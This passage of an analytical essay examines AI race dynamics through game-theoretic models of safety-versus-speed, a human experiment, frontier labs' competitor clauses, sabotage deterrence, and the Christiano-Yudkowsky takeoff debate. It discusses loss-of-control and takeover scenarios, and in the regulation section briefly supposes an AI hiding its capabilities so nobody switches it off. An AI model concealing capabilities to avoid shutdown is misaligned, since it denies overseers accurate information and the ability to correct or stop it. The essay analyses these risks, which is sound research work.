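With both the bomb and Apollo, what people believed about the rival mattered more than what the rival was doing. AI companies can see more of each other's progress because they sell their models, but they can still overestimate what their rivals haven't released. AI also has paying customers, which Apollo lacked, so if one company pulled far ahead, spending would probably fall less than NASA's did. Work on the bomb similarly continued once it had another use.

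More money speeds up research only when people know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas argue that even 40% of American GDP probably couldn't have produced an atomic bomb between 1932 and 1935, because the basic science wasn't ready. In 2020, they thought a huge engineering effort couldn't yet complete the remaining work on AI, and that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, more than private companies could afford. Four companies together now plan to spend about nine times that in one year, although much of it will pay for serving customers, and some of Amazon's will go to other parts of its business. Competition for money and chips will speed up research if larger budgets keep producing better models, but it may do little if the next advance needs a new idea.

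### Estimates of the race's share

Gan's model of the final stretch, described in the previous section, comes closest to a published estimate. Gan calculates that three labs would take 55 months instead of 18 if arriving early didn't improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. On these figures, the contest for the prize accounts for 37 of the 51 months that racing saves compared with a common rule.

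However, the size of this effect depends largely on the model's assumptions, especially the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan finds that if that chance is 25%, labs without the contest put 5.2% of their computing power into research, instead of 0.33%. The model's timing formula then gives about 33 months instead of 55.

The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it leaves out any effect of competition on the building of data centres. We can roughly estimate how much that effect might matter by using Gan's assumption that quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research, which means that speed rises with the square root of computing power.

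| Share of research computing power that exists because of rivalry | How much slower research would be without it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 50% |

Nobody has measured the values in the first column. The true figure is probably above zero, given how much Google has spent while its new products hurt its old ones, and probably well below 100%, because customers already want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply. The table also leaves out the effects of rivalry on secrecy, duplicated work and the movement of researchers between labs. Even in the last row, competition only doubles the speed of research, much less than the fivefold increase in the simple patent race.

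## Does a nearer finish line make competitors take more risks?

Developers who believe that a decisive finish line is close have a reason to spend less time on safety, because a delay could make them lose the race. Formal models mostly support this, although the size of the lead and the harm from losing can matter as much as the distance left. There is much less direct evidence, mainly one online experiment with mixed results, reports about testing, and changes that leading AI companies have made to their own safety rules.

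### Trading safety for speed

In the patent-race models, labs speed up by spending more money, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that speed up by skipping precautions. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

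A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A more decisive finish line would probably raise enmity, because the winner could do more to the losers.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the runner-up overtake. Let Δ be the leader's lead, measured here in capability and not in months. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it about that chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

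s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because it could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, while staying behind would be worth only 0.3.

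Either halving the lead to 0.1 or doubling enmity to 1 would halve the leader's safety. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could take every precaution. The model doesn't include time, so a nearer finish line affects safety only if it changes the lead or makes losing seem worse.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

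| Maximum capability | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. An exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to about 1% for five, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

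Ignorance is safest because teams that don't know their position in the race can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it. This counts against calls for AI companies to be more open about their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements. Complete ignorance isn't realistic, since labs release their models.

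In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that the number of competitors matters. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, a larger part of it goes to speed. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

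In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how many firms are racing.

### The number of rounds left

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the distance to the finish in its model. Two teams share income from their current products in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe teams move faster and avoid the cost of the precautions that safe teams take, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. They also earn nothing in any round in which someone discovers their unsafe work.

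In one case, the prize is worth 10,000 and the teams' products earn 4 per round in total. Precautions cost 1 per round, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe team has a 60% chance of a setback and a 10% chance of discovery in each round. The model's payoff formulas give these averages per round:

| Length of race | Team's choice | Payoff if rival is safe | Payoff if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
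| 100 rounds | Safe | 51 | 0.8 |
| 100 rounds | Unsafe | 61 | 31 |
| 1 million rounds | Safe | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 1 million rounds | Unsafe | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In the short race, a team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both were safe. In the long race, a team does better by being safe whatever its rival does, because the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round and steady income matters more than finishing first.

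When the finish is near, income from products hardly matters. Two unsafe teams finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. If p is greater than 1 − 1/v, both teams do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe. For unsafe teams that are 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33%.

That isn't enough to make safe behaviour spread. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, an unsafe team wins three times the share of the prize that a safe team does. So safe behaviour takes over only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, the teams end up unsafe although they would all prefer to be safe. With more teams, this range grows until safe behaviour doesn't take over even when the risk is high.

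Below 33%, unsafe development is also better for the group in the model, because everyone gets the benefits sooner. This result counts only the racing teams' payoffs, so it may not hold for an accident that would mainly hurt other people.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company with one rival. In every round, both companies chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

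The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it in half the rounds.

Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90%. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

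The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis done after these null results. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.34 times as high for each step they were behind. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, being one step behind would correspond to a 57% chance. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated relationship was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

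The rival's behaviour was more strongly associated with risk-taking. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe after their rival chose Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis registered in advance.

The experiment's rules may have produced some of the pattern. Since losers couldn't suffer a setback, a player far behind had little to lose by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real AI company that is behind can still cause an accident. Every participant also had a rival and expected a race of the same length, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful or whether a nearer finish would have.

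### Testing times and competitor clauses

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of new models from months to days, and people familiar with the tests linked this to pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but automated tests are most useful for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

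The same month, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most capable models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

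In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

These rules closely resemble the models. Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on its lead, much as the leader's safety does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI's clause resembles a strategy that Han and colleagues call conditionally safe, in which a team starts out safe and then copies its rival. As evidence that competition affects safety decisions, the clauses are better than the experiment, because the companies wrote them to govern their own decisions. But the clauses don't show how much risk the companies have added.

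A company's promise to stay careful as long as its rivals do can also support caution, since a rival that stays safe knows that the company will too. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can slow its competitors by convincingly committing to be careful. That is harder with a policy that has an exception for competition. Their model also suggests why executives might call for regulation while continuing to race. A rule that binds everyone would let each company slow down without losing its place, UChicago News reports.

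### Does racing defeat itself?

Governments face a similar choice. The case for racing usually rests on the belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this belief for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing a mistake.

If the advantage really were decisive, they argue, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. The rival could spy instead, which would be less violent, but successful spying would let it keep up. Losing control of such a powerful system would also threaten the country that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and fast progress would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

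Katzke and Futerman call the result a *trust dilemma*. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, racing is better whatever the rival does.

With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because a state gains so little from racing alone. If it got 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in two, and if it got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. So the argument depends heavily on whether a state could win safely and without provoking a war.

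*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) covers several of these situations in one model. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. If a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with losing, both states pause out of self-interest. If the states are almost level and fear losing more than a catastrophe, both race. In other cases, both would pause if they trusted each other. In still others, the leader pauses but the follower races to overtake.

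In this model, greater certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, because the leader becomes more confident of winning and the follower more desperate. Signs that superintelligence is close could have the same effect, but they might also make its dangers more believable, which would push states towards a pause. Roussel and colleagues think that concern about losing control is already growing, and they cite expert statements and opinion polls.

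### Sabotage as a brake

Fear among rivals might also slow the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage, because its rivals would be threatened either way. If it lost control of its AI, every other state would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate them. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

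*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks on AI projects could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat alone discouraged provocative projects, states might not need to carry out any attacks, and getting closer to the finish line would make a state more cautious.

The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A gradual last step would give rivals longer to watch and negotiate. If they expected a sudden one, they might feel they had to attack early, on weak evidence.

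Katzke and Futerman see sabotage mainly as a way a race could turn into a war. A government might wrongly expect a limited strike on data centres not to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing this danger by agreeing clearly on how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

The nuclear precedents are weak evidence that threats would stop a project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their arsenals.

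### Does race talk create the race?

Rendall and colleagues worry that American leaders could provoke a race with China by saying they are already in one. In 2024, a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues write that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but may decide that it has to compete if it hears its rival promise to win.

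Whether talk of a race can start one depends on which dilemma the states face. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would race anyway, so talk would make little difference. In a trust dilemma, talk could start a race that neither side wanted by convincing each that the other won't hold back. Apollo showed that a country can race against a rival that hasn't yet committed to the same goal.

Talk of an AI race can also benefit the people who use it. Jensen Huang has used it to argue for selling chips to China. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has called for policies that speed up American innovation and slow its rivals. The Trump administration has used it as a reason to remove regulation.

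The competition involves investment as well as talk. In late 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. One company's plan doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to race, but American officials may find it hard to tell a company's ambition from a government's decision.

### The risk of falling behind

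Supporters of racing answer that coming second to an authoritarian government would be worse than the dangers of speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has warned that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

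Katzke and Futerman show the strength of this argument with an example. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome the United States considers just as bad. The United States should then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. The answer would change if a verifiable agreement could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, or if living under Chinese dominance were less than half as bad as losing control.

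Katzke and Futerman also doubt that an American victory would protect democracy. Whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign armies could probably use it to overpower opponents at home too, and a rushed, secret project would allow little public oversight. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might race and still lose.

The example also treats the 10% risk as fixed. If a race led both countries to cut back on precautions, that risk could rise above 20%, and the United States would have been safer holding back. This is less of a problem for a country with a long lead, which can take precautions and still finish first.

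## Why might the last step be gradual?

A sudden last step would make a small lead more valuable, but competition may itself make the last step gradual. Christiano argued in 2018 that when many developers are trying to build transformative AI, someone will build and sell slightly worse versions first. His best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to surpass people suddenly and kill them. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument at length online.

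### The argument from competition

Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone can usually build it earlier.
2. AI slightly worse than transformative AI would already be extremely valuable. It would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
3. Many companies and governments want that value and can raise the money to pursue it.
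4. Someone therefore builds the worse version first, and the final version is a small step from what already exists.

Christiano illustrated the third step with a funding example. If a project can raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train AI that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to states. If the final system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less on an earlier system that gave a large military advantage, and used it first.

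Competition makes a sudden jump less likely because a jump requires an opportunity that others have neglected. Suppose that progress depends on how many times the largest project's budget has doubled, and that this budget normally doubles every six months. In a neglected field where the largest project has cost $1 million, a company with $1 billion can spend a thousand times as much. That is about ten doublings, or five years of normal progress in one project. If the largest project already costs $10 billion, spending a thousand times as much would take $10 trillion, which is about a tenth of the world's annual output and more than anyone could afford.

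Christiano attributed the jump in performance of the Go-playing program AlphaGo to greater investment. A single programmer could hold the record in computer Go before DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power into it. He thought even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world's total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Spending hasn't grown that abruptly. The four largest spenders planned to spend about 1.8 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, mostly on data centres.

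Christiano didn't consider the argument conclusive. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Why "slow" means larger effects earlier

If the argument is right, the world will already be changing quickly when the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%. A slow takeoff includes that period, so at any given time before superintelligence, AI has had a larger effect than it would have in a fast one.

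Yudkowsky called this comparison misleading because it lines up the two scenarios by the date of superintelligence, which the two sides don't agree on. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they may expect AI's large effects later than Yudkowsky does. He also said the 3,000% figure didn't describe his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds.

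Even a slow takeoff could be short by ordinary standards. Christiano expected AI's output in a given field to catch up gradually with human output, and its impact to double in about a year after that, rather than in weeks.

Whether the last step is gradual or sudden affects how people can prepare. Astral Codex Ten points out that a slow takeoff would give people time to test slightly weaker systems and involve governments, though no single developer would control the outcome. In a fast takeoff, researchers would need safety methods ready in advance, without having tested them on similar systems.

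### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but less than a tenth of people's effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

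The change took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI's history began in 1955, the same share of it is about one year. That would be far too short for a four-year doubling of world output, but there is no good reason to expect AI to follow the same proportions as evolution.

Christiano replied that natural selection had not favoured chimpanzees that were good at science or technology, because those abilities did little for their survival. A small change could therefore make a large difference once those abilities became useful. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes as soon as they are available. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but few companies go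 long without one.

Christiano also used probability to limit how strongly the human case supports a jump in AI. If his explanation is right, we should expect a leap like the human one even if AI will improve smoothly. Suppose someone would have given the explanation a 50% chance before considering the evidence from evolution. For them, the leap had at least a 50% chance of happening even if intelligence doesn't naturally come in jumps. It can't have had more than a 100% chance if intelligence does, so it can at most double the odds that AI will jump. If they had given the explanation only a 10% chance, the leap could multiply the odds by up to ten.

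Yudkowsky answered that theories that explain away the few awkward facts often deserve a low probability to begin with. He also thought the reply missed what human evolution shows about intelligence. A few genetic changes to an animal that had evolved to solve the kinds of problems chimpanzees face produced one that could also build nuclear reactors. He argued that some small change in design must therefore bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers might find it too.

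Christiano's reply weakens the comparison because it gives a reason to expect AI developers to find such a change early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. But it leaves open how long they would then need to get from a weak general system to a very powerful one.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky also argued that a nearly complete technology can be worth almost nothing. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

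Yudkowsky's clearest example is the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where each neutron releases some average number of new ones. If that number is 0.999, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons, and the reaction dies out. If it is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations until something stops it. He expected AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold.

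Christiano granted that individual AI projects often fail until someone gets a detail right, but he didn't expect this at the frontier, where developers have already made the easy improvements. He argued that if a future system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, an earlier system would already have done it in a month. Similarly, he argued that if general intelligence is very useful, designers will accept high costs and slow systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak.

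Yudkowsky found this last point very plausible but thought it established too little. A developer might respond to the first weak general system by running it with a hundred times as much computing power. World output would double over four years first only if the system were useful enough to transform the economy and nobody used it, or anything similar, to build something much better during those years.

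Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Its IQ grows at a constant rate, but its effect on society changes abruptly. Christiano's second step holds only if the two rise roughly together, and smooth test scores can't establish that.

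### Secrets that markets miss

Christiano's third step holds only if developers know where the value is. Yudkowsky doubted that they do, borrowing the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a *secret*, something that people could find out but few have. Yudkowsky wrote that in Christiano's world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He thought technology often develops differently. Many people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but very few were spending it on aeroplanes. Similarly, the decisive AI might be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry.

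Christiano agreed that fields with little investment are easier to improve, but he predicted that investors would put enormous sums into every relevant kind of AI. He added that if a system could suddenly end the world, we should also see products worth $100 billion a year suddenly appear.

Computer chips were a difficult case for Christiano. He estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times their cost, and Yudkowsky asked how any company could keep such a markup if competition worked as Christiano described. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract strong rivals, and he expected the markup to shrink and computing power to get cheaper. The market is now enormous, yet the price of computing power was rising in early 2026. Strong demand may explain the rise, but competition has been slower to bring prices down than he expected.

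ChatGPT is another mixed case. Google already had similar technology, so ChatGPT was not a large technical jump, but it seemed sudden to most people. A slightly worse version existed, as Christiano would have predicted, but Google chose not to profit from it.

Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from an approach many people were already pursuing, or even from the one attracting the most investment, although he thought this was less typical of how technology develops. Since then, most of the money has gone into large language models, the same kind of AI as GPT-3, which already existed in 2021. If those models lead to transformative AI, there will have been little room for a secret as big as the one he had in mind, though a new idea from outside this line of research could still change that.

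### Regulation

Yudkowsky's last major objection was that governments would stop AI from having large economic effects before the world ended. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the years of delay come from testing and approval. Better AI can't build more houses where building them is illegal. He imagined a company whose technology could both drive a car and end the world, and in his example the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

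Christiano expected fewer obstacles in some industries, such as those that build factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, chips and everything else that goes into a data centre. Some governments might block these, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. AI could also earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over work that technology companies already pay for.

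Slow adoption can keep steady improvement in AI out of the economic output figures, which is a stronger objection to Christiano's economic test than to gradual progress itself. People inside AI companies would still see the change coming, but voters and governments might have much less warning. Progress could also stay hidden if, as Astral Codex Ten describes, an AI pretends to be less capable than it is so that nobody switches it off.

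Christiano conceded that one kind of barrier could make the last step sudden. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started using it, he thought a fast takeoff was very likely.

### How often technologies have jumped

Both men relied heavily on examples, and a list of examples can support either side. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count jumps more systematically. It measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

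They called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly broke from the earlier trend. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found that ten events had caused large, robust discontinuities in 12 of the trends (32%).

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
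| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
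| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps had little practical value. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss and its holds were never full. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but it wasn't accurate enough to hit a smaller target. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

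Grace also found far more jumps in features such as the size of a ship than in measures closer to a technology's main purpose. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to improve something. But the researchers didn't measure effort directly, and Grace lists its effect among the questions still to study.

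Transatlantic flight is better evidence for Yudkowsky's thresholds. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes lacked the range to cross until 1919, and by then they had become about four times as fast as the best liners. The record for crossing the ocean therefore jumped, even though planes had improved steadily. Similarly, AI could get steadily better at research while remaining too unreliable to do a whole project alone. However, planes were already useful for other things before 1919, and people had seen them improve.

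### Nuclear weapons

The largest jump, to nuclear weapons, is also the one people most often compare with AI. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offers an explanation that she calls speculative. Nuclear reactions release roughly 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. A nuclear explosion also needs enough material to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it. A reader disputed the second point, because the United States later built a nuclear weapon equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT, and a badly made bomb can fizzle. But even a small nuclear weapon releases far more energy per kilogram than TNT,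 so the energy gap alone may explain most of the jump.

More competition couldn't have filled that gap. Grace argues that if governments had spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would still have gone from having no bombs to having very powerful ones. Competition removes jumps that exist because nobody has tried something, but not jumps that come from physics. Whether AI will arrive gradually therefore depends partly on whether there is a similar gap in how intelligence works, and we can't learn that from economics.

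The bomb was much less of a jump in value for money, which is mostly what Christiano's argument is about. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates, in 2014 dollars, that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development included. TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton. The comparison is rough, since the figure for TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb, but nuclear weapons don't seem to have made explosions cheaper at first. The case is still worrying, because being able to destroy a city with one plane gave a country an advantage that the price per ton didn't measure.

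### What the record can show about AI

The 32% figure comes from trends that the researchers thought might contain jumps, so it is not the probability that AI will jump. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, classifies 12 of 50 technologies as having big discontinuities. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

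The likelihood of a jump also depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress. An average trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, which makes one unlikely in any particular decade. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The second figure is probably more relevant to AI, which can make as much progress in ten years as some older technologies made in a century.

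A jump in AI could also matter without meeting AI Impacts' definition, which excludes anything worth less than ten years of progress. The researchers found no jump that large in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the present boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But if a takeoff would otherwise last three years, a jump worth three years could skip all of it.

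Jumps often came with a lasting change in the speed of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which progress changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, after the first ceramic superconductors, the record temperature for superconductivity rose about 14 times as fast as before. None of these older technologies could improve itself, so a jump in AI might start a period of faster progress even if AI doesn't improve itself.

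### The exchange in hindsight

Yudkowsky and Christiano already disagreed about how to interpret AI progress before 2021. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 had made believers in smooth progress look wrong. Christiano thought predictions based on Yudkowsky's view would have done badly, and complained that the view ruled out so little in advance.

Christiano's forecasts about investment have done well. He said the world would be getting "crazy" when Google was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and buyers were bidding up the price of chips. Alphabet plans capital spending on that scale for 2026, although most of it isn't for automating research. Computing power also became more expensive.

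He was less accurate about the speed of growth. He guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Revenue at the frontier AI companies as a whole has grown much faster than that. Even so, the companies sold many weaker models first, so their products did not appear suddenly.

Soon afterwards, the two men did record different forecasts of whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if it happened, he might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

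An update of that size makes sense if Yudkowsky's view made the result about twice as likely, since doubling the odds raises a probability of 30% to 46%. But the result was more early than abrupt. A slightly worse version had come a year before, when a Google DeepMind system missed a gold medal by one point, using much more time than the contestants had.

The economic part of Christiano's forecast hasn't come true so far either. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. World output is still growing at about 3% a year. Yudkowsky also asked whether anything could confirm his own view before the end of the world. Christiano thought nothing could confirm its central claim, that general intelligence has a simple core,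 because finding the core would apparently end the world immediately. Yudkowsky replied that in some scenarios Christiano might be able to declare him right six months before the end.

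## Why might the last step be sudden?

The main argument for a sudden last step is recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

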